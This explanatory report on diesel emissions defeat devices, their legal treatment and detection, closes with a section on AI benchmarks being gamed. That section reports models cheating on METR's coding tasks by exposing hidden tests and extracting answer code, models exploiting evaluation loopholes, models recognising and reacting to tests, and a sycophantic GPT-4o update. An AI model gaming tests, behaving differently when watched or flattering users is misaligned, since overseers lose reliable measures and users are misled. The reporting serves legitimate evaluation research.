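According to the High Court summary, a broader definition of "defeat device" would establish devices in cars from every lead maker, and Leigh Day says it would do so in a majority of the sample cars. But the judge added that the claimants had not proved any reduction in the effectiveness of emissions controls for Mercedes or for most of the allegations against Ford. They had proved a reduction in several instances for Renault and Nissan, and she thought those makers' justifications would largely have failed on the evidence. Whether those Renaults and Nissans were legal therefore depends mainly on which definition applies.

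The Mercedes device shows how the judge looked for a device's purpose. It kept the engine's coolant cooler than usual, and the claimants said this stopped other software from cutting exhaust recirculation as the engine warmed up. It worked only when the outside air was between 15 and 35 °C, the engine speed was below 3,000 revolutions a minute, and several other conditions held. Its timer ran for 1,300 to 1,600 seconds, depending on the starting temperature. At 20 °C it stopped after 1,600 seconds, as Fiat's did.

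Mercedes argued that the device responded the same way to the same conditions on the road and on the rollers. It pointed out that the temperature range was wider than the test's and that the device had come on during one of the road tests. The judge accepted those facts. But together the conditions left a narrow window close to the test's, and in the trial's own measurements the device had hardly operated outside the test. Mercedes called no engineer to explain what the timer was for.

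Germany's motor vehicle authority had reached a similar view in 2019 and ordered a recall, but a German court annulled the order in November 2025. The judge treated neither decision as binding. Mercedes had already removed the device from its cars with an update in December 2015.

Dan Carder, one of the West Virginia engineers who exposed Volkswagen, gave evidence for the claimants against Ford. The judge praised him warmly but rejected all the allegations against the company.

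### Appeals, costs and damages

According to Solicitors Journal's *Lawyers aim to appeal Dieselgate ruling* (2026), the claimants asked the judge for permission to appeal, arguing that her definition was too narrow and inconsistent with EU case law and that a higher court should re-examine some of the technical evidence. She refused on 8 October 2026, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026). The claimants can still apply directly to the Court of Appeal, and Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026) announces that they intend to. In July, Mercedes and Stellantis, which owns Peugeot-Citroën, were considering appeals against the findings against them.

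The carmakers also asked for more than £120 million in interim legal costs, about £75 for each claimant, according to Law360's *Carmakers Seek £120M In Interim Costs After Dieselgate Win*. The claimants warned that their insurance might not cover the costs.

The judge did agree with them that a buyer can sue the maker for damages over an illegal device, even though the regulation does not mention such a right. That ruling could matter later. But she rejected the argument that an illegal device automatically breaches the contract of sale, because English law considers all the circumstances of the sale.

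The court listed a further trial for October 2026 to settle damages and other remedies. Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing* reports that Mercedes told a London court that motorists had lost nothing. That argument is plausible because the judge was not persuaded that the company's device had increased NOx in the sample car. To recover much, buyers would probably have to show that they overpaid for a car with an illegal device, regardless of its actual emissions.

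### Purpose against effect

The English and EU readings give different results for the cases in this section. The London court did not consider the Fiat, so the English result for that car is an inference.

| Device | Rule based on purpose (England) | Rule based on effect (EU Court) |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen's stored test cycles | Illegal | Illegal |
| Mercedes coolant device | Illegal, though nobody proved that it raised NOx | Depends on proof of an effect |
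| Fiat's 1,600-second timer | Probably illegal, if a court infers the purpose from its length | Illegal unless an exception applies |
| Thermal window of 15 to 33 °C | Legal, unless its purpose is to do better in the test | Illegal unless an exception applies |
| Renault's reduced controls at high load | Legal | Probably illegal |

The Mercedes and Renault entries are awkward for the English definition, because the court condemned a device with no proven effect on the air and cleared devices with a proven one. This makes sense if the law exists to stop makers from deceiving the regulator, but less sense if it exists to reduce NOx, which harms people equally whether or not an engineer was thinking of the test.

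A rule based on purpose also favours makers that leave their purpose unclear. Volkswagen's stored test cycles had no innocent explanation. A maker that sets its limits slightly wider than the test, and whose engineers write nothing down, gets much the same advantage with a better defence. That defence doesn't always work, and Mercedes lost despite its wider limits. But proving purpose is expensive. Mercedes spent £7 million disclosing more than 670,000 documents, and only about 150 were included in the trial bundles.

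A rule based on effect avoids the question of motive, but the effect also proved difficult to measure. An expert for Mercedes thought that repeated tests of one car on the same rollers typically vary by about 10 per cent either way. If that range is two standard deviations, one standard deviation is 5 per cent. Detecting a device that raises NOx by 5 per cent would then take about eight runs with the device and eight without, because the standard error of the difference would be 5% × √(2/8), or 2.5 per cent. A device that doubles NOx would show up in a single pair of runs.

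The parties in London had time for few repeat tests, the cars were several years old, and for many of the alleged devices no test isolated the effect. When they switched off one device, the Mercedes coolant device, NOx in the official test did not change materially. Phone reviewers have a much easier job with the renamed-app test. UL can therefore enforce a rule that doesn't depend on intent, while the same rule for cars leads to long arguments about measurement.

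A rule based on effects can also be too broad. Every engine works differently at −10 °C than at 20 °C, so a ban on any weakening of emissions controls covers nearly every diesel. Whether a car is legal then depends on the exceptions, and so largely on whoever judges whether its engine needs protecting.

The American system handles this better than either European court has, because it judges devices by their effect and requires makers to declare them before a sale, though it still relies on makers to be honest. A maker's purpose matters later, when a court has to choose between a recall and a prison sentence.

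## Did new tests and penalties stop the gaming?

New tests made it harder to sell a car that is clean only in the laboratory, but they did not end the gaming. There is little evidence that penalties alone would have ended it. After 2015 the EPA began testing cars in ways makers could not predict, and the European Union required new models to pass a test on the road. Neither reform cleaned up the cars already sold. Those depended on repairs, which were much better in the United States than in Europe.

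### Unannounced tests in the United States

On 25 September 2015, a week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA wrote to all carmakers, telling them to expect tests on additional driving cycles in conditions that drivers normally meet. It warned that the tests might delay approval (EPA, 2015). The letter relied on an existing regulation, so the agency could have run such tests earlier without a new law.

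The agency calls this "special testing", which, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General, includes variations on the standard cycles, entirely new cycles and road drives with portable instruments. Even a small variation could expose software like Volkswagen's. If a technician drove the parts of the city cycle in a different order, the car would cover the same total distance in the same time, but the distance it had covered by any given minute would probably not fit the stored curves.

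The EPA and California's regulator keep their exact methods secret. Secret tests are normally hard to repeat and compare, but these only have to show whether a car behaves differently outside the published cycles. If it does, the agency can ask the maker to explain. The EPA still uses the published cycles to decide whether the car meets the limits.

Special testing has caught other makers, including Fiat Chrysler, and outside experts told the auditors that it was the most important safeguard against defeat devices. The auditors judged the EPA's controls effective partly because of these cases, but the cases don't show how many makers went undetected.

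The auditors also worried that special testing might not last. In 2018 the division that approves cars had no written procedures for it, and its staff had not grown since 2012, although the number of applications and cars on the road had. The auditors recommended writing procedures so that the EPA would be less likely to drop the tests when money was short, and the agency agreed to do so.

### Road tests in Europe

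Since September 2017, Europe has required new diesel models to pass a road test as part of the approval process. A Euro 6 diesel could at first emit 168 mg of NOx per kilometre in this test, 2.1 times the laboratory limit. From January 2020 it could emit 120 mg, 1.5 times the limit. ICCT reports that the programme covered all new cars sold in Europe from 2019, and that India, China, South Korea and Japan have adopted versions of it.

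Since 2016, carmakers have had to declare any function that weakens or switches off the emissions controls, according to *Manipulating vehicle emissions*, a review in the Joint Research Centre's repository. Another reform was due to give approval authorities and test firms access to cars' software from September 2020.

A road test is harder to recognise than a laboratory cycle because traffic, hills and weather vary between drives. But the European road test has published boundaries for conditions such as temperature. A maker could in principle design a car to run clean within those boundaries and pollute outside them, so regulators also need other tests.

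### How to find a defeat device without reading the code

To prove that a car has a defeat device, ICCT points out, an investigator must show how the car sensed that it was in normal use and how its emissions controls changed as a result. Bernard, German and colleagues (2019), in *Catching Defeat Devices*, set out seven steps for doing this by measurement:

1. Choose a suspicious model from roadside measurements or earlier tests, because a full investigation is slow and expensive.
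2. Use cheap sensors to confirm that the car passes the official test but emits more on the road.
3. Fit instruments that measure the exhaust before and after the cleaning equipment. Keep them separate from the car's own electronics, in case the software reacts to them.
4. Drive the car on the road, changing one condition at a time, until its emissions jump.
5. Do the same in the laboratory, starting with the official test and moving gradually towards normal driving.
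6. Compare the results with how the equipment should behave. A catalyst's efficiency, for instance, should follow its temperature.
7. Ask the maker to explain. Only a regulator can compel an answer, so the researchers left this step out.

Measuring NOx both as it leaves the engine and at the tailpipe shows which emissions control changed. If more NOx leaves the engine, the car is probably recirculating less exhaust. If the amount leaving the engine is steady but more comes out of the tailpipe, the catalyst is removing less of it.

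The strongest sign of cheating is that a car's emissions rise when test conditions change and stay high when the official conditions return. Volkswagen's original software would have produced this pattern because it stayed in road mode until the next engine start. A car that also has high emissions in the official test is more likely to be faulty.

The researchers tried the method on two Mercedes C-Class diesels approved under Euro 6 before the road test applied. The table combines results from their paper and ICCT's *A Step-by-Step Methodology for Vehicle Testing to Catch Defeat Devices* (2019).

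| Test | Car | Temperature | NOx, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official test, cold engine | C200 | 23 °C | 0.85 |
| Official test, air conditioning on | C200 | 23 °C | 1.5 |
| Official cycle, warm engine | C200 | 23 °C | 2.6 |
| Official cycle on a track, warm engine | C200 | 16 °C | 3.3 |
| European road test, average of four runs | C200 | 9–15 °C | 4.7 |
| Ordinary driving on the road | C180 | 2–7 °C | 8.3 |
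| More realistic city cycle in the laboratory | C180 | 23 °C | 9.9 |
| The same city cycle | C180 | 12 °C | 16 |
| The same city cycle | C180 | 0 °C | 20 |

The warm-engine result is suspicious because a warm start should lower emissions. In American diesels, emissions after a warm start average 15 per cent of those after a cold start, but the C200 emitted three times as much after a warm start as after a cold one.

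On a test track, the team also drove the C200 around the same lap 14 times. From the tenth lap the car injected less urea, although the conditions and the NOx leaving the engine had hardly changed. The researchers suspected a trigger based on time, distance or the amount of urea already used.

In four runs of the European road test, the car's emissions ranged from 2.6 to 7.3 times the limit. Even the cleanest run would have failed under the first allowance of 2.1 times the limit, so the test would have kept the car off the market without anyone having to identify a defeat device.

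Germany's motor vehicle authority later identified five devices it considered illegal in the Mercedes Vito van, which has a similar engine. Mercedes denied wrongdoing. The finding gives the method some support, but it concerned a different vehicle. The method identifies a trigger and its effect but not the maker's purpose, so it would help a regulator in the United States more than a claimant in England.

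### Are diesels cleaner on the road?

The best evidence comes from roadside instruments, which measure emissions from cars as they drive past. A maker cannot prepare a car for this test, and the instruments can measure far more cars than a team with portable equipment can. But they record only a moment of each trip, so researchers average the results for many cars with the same engine.

Measurements in European cities by the TRUE Initiative, which involves the ICCT, show that most diesels built before 2018 still emit a lot of NOx. ICCT (2025) links the 2018 cut-off to the introduction of the road test. It estimates that 16 million vehicles with suspicious emissions, from all manufacturers, are still in use in Europe and the United Kingdom.

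The older cars also had high NOx emissions in other data. ICCT's *Reassessment of Excess NOx from European Diesel Cars* combines about 1,400 government tests with independent tests and roadside measurements of Euro 5 and early Euro 6 diesels. Between 77 and 100 per cent of the test results and vehicle averages exceeded the ICCT's threshold for suspicion, depending on the data source and emissions standard.

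The road test probably caused much of the improvement in newer cars. In 2014, Franco's team had found that the cars it tested emitted on average 7.1 times the Euro 6 limit for NOx on the road. A typical car from that group would have had to cut its NOx by about 70 per cent to meet the first allowance and almost 80 per cent to meet the second. But Europe also introduced a new laboratory cycle in September 2017, carmakers had just been required to declare devices, and they had all seen what happened to Volkswagen. Comparing older and newer cars cannot separate the effects of these changes.

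The delay has done serious harm. ICCT cites an estimate by the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air that suspiciously high diesel emissions caused 124,000 premature deaths between 2009 and 2024. The figure comes from a model, and suspicious emissions do not prove that a maker cheated, but the extra NOx is harmful either way.

### The repairs in the United States and Europe

Volkswagen had to offer American owners a buyback or, where regulators approved one, a repair. James Tate, a transport expert at the University of Leeds, told Unearthed, Greenpeace's investigative news site, that most American repairs required a completely different emissions control system.

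Some cars needed only new software. In 2017 the EPA approved a software change that made the emissions controls on automatic Passats from model years 2012 to 2014 work effectively in all typical driving. These cars already had urea injection, but the old software had restricted its use.

In Europe, Volkswagen relied mainly on software fixes. *Dieselgate*, an article from the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, estimates that software fixes to diesel cars reduce NOx by about 25 per cent, while new hardware reduces it by 60 to 95 per cent. A car that emitted 600 mg of NOx per kilometre would still emit 450 mg after a software fix, 2.5 times the Euro 5 limit of 180 mg. With new hardware, it would emit between 30 and 240 mg.

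John German of the ICCT called the European changes "minimal and not much of a fix", according to Clean Energy Wire's *Volkswagen’s diesel fixes in EU much less effective than in the US* (2018). An Italian consumer group reported that emissions rose after the repair, according to The Truth About Cars' *Volkswagen's Diesel Fix Actually Makes Emissions Worse, Consumer Group Claims* (2016), though one group's test is weak evidence about millions of cars. The 2022 EU Court ruling is more damaging because it held that the temperature window in Volkswagen's update was a defeat device.

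A recall also works only if owners bring in their cars. By July 2018 Volkswagen had repaired about 80 per cent of the 8.5 million affected cars in the EU, according to Věra Jourová, then the EU's justice commissioner. The rate was 96 per cent in Germany but only 36 per cent in Romania.

American regulators could pressure Volkswagen by refusing to approve its next models. In Europe, the company claimed that it had broken no rules, according to Transport & Environment, a clean transport campaign group.

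### What the scandal cost Volkswagen

The scandal had cost Volkswagen €31.3 billion by 2020, according to Motor1's *Volkswagen Fears Colossal Emissions Fine is Coming*, and more than €33 billion by May 2025, according to Claims Journal (2025). The total includes fines, compensation and repairs.

Most of the cost came from the United States, which had about 5 per cent of the cars. By early 2018, Volkswagen had agreed to pay about $25 billion there, or $43,000 a car. Depending on the exchange rate, this leaves roughly €11 billion for the other 10.4 million cars, or about €1,000 each.

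Bernard and colleagues estimate that a complete NOx trap for a two-litre car costs roughly $360 and a urea system $800, so a maker that fitted an inferior system could save hundreds of dollars a car. Even if cheating saved the full $800, a bill as large as Volkswagen's in the United States would make it unprofitable for any firm that expected more than a 2 per cent chance of being caught. If the bill were €1,000 a car, cheating would be unprofitable only for a firm that thought it would probably be caught.

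The executives themselves paid little of this. The damage attributed to Rupert Stadler, the former head of Audi, was about €300 million, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Dieselskandal* (2026). He had agreed to pay €4.1 million, or 1.4 per cent of that. Insurers were to pay €270 million of the €288 million that Volkswagen expected from all its settlements with former executives, according to TRT World's *German prosecutors charge former Volkswagen CEO with false testimony*.

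### Did the penalties deter anyone?

The record before 2015 suggests that small penalties did not stop the gaming. The EPA's list of earlier cases involving cars begins in 1973 with Chrysler, Toyota and General Motors, which had removed temperature sensors from new vehicles. Volkswagen had a case in 1974. General Motors appears again in 1995. Toyota appears again in 2003, for not disclosing limits in the leak detection of 2.2 million vehicles. The repeat cases came decades later and most involved different technology, but being caught once did not keep a company from being caught again.

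Cummins is a more direct test of whether penalties stopped the gaming. It was one of seven engine makers that signed the 1998 settlement over truck engines, and it later agreed to pay $1.675 billion over engines in pickups. That was about 20 times the civil penalty all seven had paid together in the earlier settlement.

After the 1998 cases, the EPA also added tests of trucks' emissions in real driving, which took full effect in 2007, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Demonstrates Effective Controls for Its On-Road Heavy-Duty Vehicle Compliance Program* (2019). The agency supervises some large pickups under its car programme, which had no routine road tests until 2015, and this may explain why the truck tests did not catch the Cummins engines.

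It is harder to say whether a penalty as large as Volkswagen's deters other firms. Regulators began using less predictable tests at about the same time as the expected fine rose, so if carmakers now cheat less, the reason could be either the higher chance of detection or the larger fine. The European road test also works without deterrence, since a model that fails it cannot go on sale.

### Gaming that the new tests can miss

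Changing the driving cycle does not help if the laboratory has set the rollers wrongly. The rollers must resist the wheels as much as air, tyres and friction would on a real road at each speed. If a maker understates this resistance, called the road load, the engine does less work in every laboratory test, and the car appears cleaner and more fuel-efficient than it is. Understating the road load would not affect a test on a real road. EPA audits of road loads led to a $100 million civil penalty, probably the 2014 fine that Volkswagen's lawyers had treated as a precedent.

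Owners can also cheat after a vehicle has passed every test, by installing software that switches off its emissions controls (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2025). Selling this software is not always illegal, although installing and using it usually is. Hauliers that use it can undercut competitors that leave the controls on. Only inspections of vehicles in use can detect this cheating.

The EU fines a carmaker €95 for every gram per kilometre by which its cars' average carbon dioxide emissions exceed its target, multiplied by the number of cars it sells. A maker that was 5 grams over the target on a million cars would owe €475 million. Plug-in hybrids bring the average down because their official figures assume that owners charge them regularly. An owner who rarely does so burns more fuel than the official figure. This fault in the test isn't necessarily gaming, but it rewards makers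 for selling cars that emit more on the road than their official figures show.

### Enforcement since 2025

The American ban on defeat devices in heavy vehicles was still in force in July 2026, according to *Prohibition of defeat devices* in the eCFR, an unofficial online copy of federal regulations. The same rule lets the EPA test any vehicle or engine in conditions that drivers would normally meet. But the EPA had similar powers over cars before 2015 and did not use them in a way that would have exposed Volkswagen.

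A ban deters a maker only if the maker expects it to be enforced, and the EPA can continue special testing only while it has the staff.

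## Have tests of AI models been gamed in the same ways?

Some tests of AI models have been gamed in the same ways, but the evidence that the developer meant to do so is usually much weaker than it was against Volkswagen. In April 2025 Meta entered one version of its Llama 4 model in a public ranking and released a different one. Answers to a popular coding test have appeared in the training data of several developers' models, probably because the answers were public. Newer models also recognise many tests as tests, but they seem to have learned to do so in training, and recognising a test does not always improve their results.

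### Meta's entry in the chatbot ranking

LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, ranks AI models by popular vote. A user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into scores that work much like chess ratings:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 per cent of its votes, and one with a 17-point lead about 52 per cent.

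Meta's entry on LMArena, labelled "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", ranked second behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Many users assumed this was the model Meta was releasing, but when they tried the released one, they noticed it lacked the ranked version's expressive, emoji-filled style. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the contests, and The Decoder (2025) reports that the ranked version had consistently given longer and more heavily formatted answers. LMArena also added the released version to the ranking, where it placed below several older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

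Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had correctly labelled its entry as experimental. But Meta had not explained that the result did not apply to the model people could download. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025), and later changed its rules.

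The label makes this milder than secretly sending a laboratory a golden sample. But anyone who used the ranking to choose a model was still misled, because the model in second place was not available.

### Picking the best of 27

A developer can also raise its score by entering many versions and publishing only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on 2 million LMArena contests and found that the site let a few large companies do this. Meta had 27 unnamed versions in the ranking shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting those in a separate ranking for images. Google had 10, and the researchers found none from academic laboratories.

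A developer has good reasons to try several candidates before choosing one, but the highest of several scores is partly luck. To show this, the team entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

The margin of error on the identical copies was about 20 points. If that is the usual 95 per cent interval, the standard error is about 10 points, so a 17-point difference between two identical copies is not unusual. The best of 27 identical copies would score on average about two standard errors, or 20 points, above its true strength. Real versions differ in quality, so a developer would gain more by picking the best, but part of that gain would be genuine if it released the version it picked.

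Singh's team also simulated the gain from private testing, but the paper's two estimates, about 100 points from 10 versions and about 50 points from 20, are hard to reconcile. The researchers could not see the private versions' scores, so nobody outside LMArena and Meta knows how much Meta gained. The paper discloses that most of the team worked for Cohere, whose own models compete in the ranking.

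### Training on the test

In the same paper, Singh and colleagues studied the effect of tuning a model for a test. They trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from LMArena. Raising that share from zero to 70 per cent lifted the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of questions like those LMArena's users ask, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but did little for its performance on the other tasks they tried. This resembles the washing machine that was efficient only at the official loads, except that here the researchers controlled the tuning and could measure the results.

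A more important case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs that developers used for about a year and a half to compare how well models write code. A model receives a description of a bug and the unrepaired code, and it passes if its repair gets through tests it cannot see. The bugs came from public projects, so the correct repairs were public too, and developers often train models on public code.

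In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons, the first being that some of its problems were faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that one of the company's models had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4 per cent). In most of these, the hidden tests required the repair to be written in a particular way, such as with a function name that the description never mentioned, and so rejected other repairs that worked.

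The second reason was that models had already seen some of the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about each bug, trying different approaches over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem description for some bugs. Gemini did so given only a bug's reference number.

GPT-5 had the answers while it asked the questions, so it might have leaked them. OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks, and its staff also read some examples themselves. The Gemini case is hard to explain by a leak. The audit is good evidence that all three models had been exposed to part of the test, but it does not show how much of it.

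GPT-5.2 solved 31 faulty problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible without inside knowledge. Its written reasoning on one drew on memorised release notes for the project, which mentioned the setting that the hidden tests required. The 31 problems make up 6.2 per cent of the test, and the best published score had risen by 6 percentage points, from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent, in the previous six months. Some of the 31 solutions may have been lucky guesses, but memory could account for roughly as much of a score as those six months of apparent progress.

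Nothing in the audit suggests that a developer deliberately trained its model on the answers. A company that trains on most of the public code on the internet will include the answers unless it takes care to leave them out. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the test independently, now marks it as flawed on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, but later audited it and estimated that about 30 per cent of its tasks were broken as well.

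### How often models recognise a test

Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". They measure it by asking the model, reading its written reasoning, or examining its internal workings.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) examined whether AI models can tell tests from real use. It collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and had 12 models judge which were which. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. This shows that models can tell the difference when asked, but not that they think about it unprompted.

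Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can count how often it mentions a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in up to a third of runs in some tests, according to Li and colleagues. Anthropic saw the rate for its Claude Sonnet 4.5 rise from 20 to 80 per cent during training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, includes later results from Apollo. GPT-6 Astra mentioned a test in 41.1 per cent of samples, against 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest setting, the rate was 50.6 per cent. In its next report, OpenAI described still more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra was aware of being tested, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

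A model can also recognise a test without writing that down, so counting mentions gives only a minimum. Anthropic has an investigator examine the model's internal activity, and a judge scores each record from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test seemed to affect the model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of records, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models.

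| Method | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to classify records | 12 models | 0.76 to 0.89 (0.5 is guessing) |
| Count mentions in its reasoning, in Apollo's tests | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| The same | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1%, or 50.6% at the highest setting |
| Count mentions, in replayed real tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| The same | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Examine internal activity | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

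The rates are not comparable across methods. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) notes that developers' reports use different measures, some of what a model represents internally and some of what it expresses. The tests also differ. Apollo's put a model in contrived situations that tempt it to deceive. For the replayed tasks, OpenAI used its new models to rerun about 54,000 jobs that its staff had given to its coding tool, Codex. Astra mentioned a test far less often in the replayed tasks than in Apollo's tests, but still more often than the models that had done the original work, at 0.76 per cent.

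### Does recognition change the result?

Volkswagen's software recognised the test and then changed the engine settings. An AI model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently, and the evidence on whether models do is mixed.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. Another study it cites found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. Anthropic reported "only modest behavioral effects" for its model Claude Opus 4.8. The LessWrong post criticises the company's report on Mythos 5.2 for giving neither the size nor the direction of the effect, even though Mythos 5.2 was the more aware model.

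In November 2026, OpenAI published a comparison by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. They compared how well models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from anonymised records of real Codex use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of the test runs and in only 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real ones.

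This is the reverse of the diesel case, and the researchers' explanation is that the models guessed the purpose of the test wrongly. Models respected the warning 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that they should, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for one of those instructions. The test situations only approximately matched real ones, and six models from one company are a small sample. But the study does show that a model can do worse on a test because it recognises that it is being tested.

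Even a good result is hard to interpret when the model has noticed the test. Apollo found little misbehaviour in Astra, but concluded that this was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, because Astra showed so much awareness of being tested and the testing lasted only three days. OpenAI checked whether such awareness explained Astra's better behaviour in the replayed Codex tasks. Astra took 53 per cent fewer seriously misaligned actions than GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and about 57 per cent fewer in the tasks where neither model mentioned a test. Mentions of a test therefore do not explain the improvement, although Astra recognising tests without saying so still might.

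The closest parallel to Volkswagen's software is a 2025 laboratory experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting the model's internal activity, they could then make it behave in a test as it did with real users. So a developer could build such a model, but none of these studies shows that any developer has done so in a product.

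### When the model games the test

AI models can also cheat on tests by themselves. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, gives models software tasks that take skilled people from minutes to many hours. It estimates a "50 per cent time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol this way but could not settle on an estimate.

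METR (2026) reports that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
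|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Leave them out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count them as successes | over 270 | – |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. Counting cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving the attempts out removes several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model. METR instead judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the general trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

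METR also suspects that the wording of its instructions affects how often models cheat. Training seems to matter too, since the rates differ widely between developers. Gray Swan, a security start-up, found in late 2026 that across 25 scenarios GPT-6.2 Astra exploited loopholes in 0.8 per cent of attempts and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*.

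### The flattering update

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows that a test can miss a problem even when nobody games it. OpenAI released the same model it had tested, and there is no evidence that the model recognised the tests. It passed because the tests did not measure flattery.

According to OpenAI, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this pushed the model towards agreement and weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Other changes involving memory and newer data may have added to the effect, although each had looked beneficial by itself. The user trial was little help because it relied partly on the same kind of rating, so a model that had just learned to earn approval was likely to do well in it.

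Expert testers had a better chance of noticing the flattery, but nobody had asked them to look for it, and some were more concerned about tone and style. A few raised doubts, but OpenAI gave more weight to the good numbers.

Users exposed the problem within days. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that they complained the model was obsequious, and that by Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. The full withdrawal began on Monday and took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

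Volkswagen's software went undiscovered for years because drivers cannot see or smell how much NOx their cars emit. ChatGPT's flattery, by contrast, was visible to its 500 million weekly users. Users would be much slower to notice a fault that appeared in one conversation in 10,000 or made answers subtly less accurate.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The biggest difference is that an AI model can recognise tests without anyone programming it to. Volkswagen's engineers stored curves that matched official test cycles, and Contag's team could find them in the code. An AI model learns this ability from its training data, much as it learns grammar, and larger models are better at it. An investigator may find signs of recognition inside a model, but these would not show whether a developer intended it.

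A definition based on purpose, like the one the English court adopted for cars, would therefore exclude most of these cases. It would not cover an unintended difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in use, however large, or a coding score that rose because the training data happened to contain the answers. Meta's ranking entry comes closest to meeting the definition, since Meta tuned that version for the kind of votes that decided the ranking. A developer's position could also change if it kept advertising a score after learning that its model had seen the answers, because it could then hardly call the advantage accidental.

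A definition based on effect would cover more, but it would also be hard to apply to models. In OpenAI's study, the models behaved better in real use than in the test, so a regulator concerned with harm to users would have had nothing to prohibit. UL's rule that a phone may not detect a benchmark would make no sense for a model that learns to detect tests during training. In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic instead accepts that the model may notice a test and asks it to behave the same way regardless.

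AI developers also differ from Volkswagen, which had to satisfy regulators, and phone makers, which had to satisfy benchmark publishers, because they usually run their own release tests. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies. Running its own tests gives a developer less motive to cheat, because if it fools them it ends up with a product it does not understand, and users may find the fault within days. The motive is stronger for public rankings and benchmarks, where a high score attracts customers, as it does for phones.

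Outside testers of AI models depend on the developer's cooperation, whereas the West Virginia team could rent a car. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions and that both sides understood it as a check for confidential information. But it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

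Few laws apply to the gaming of AI tests. An ordinary AI update has no equivalent of the NOx limit that a diesel car must meet before it can go on sale. Kumari reports that companies have called for government oversight to establish common safety standards, which suggests that such standards are still a long way off. LMArena responded to Meta by publishing the votes, adding the released model and rewriting its policy, which is about as much as UL can do to a phone maker.

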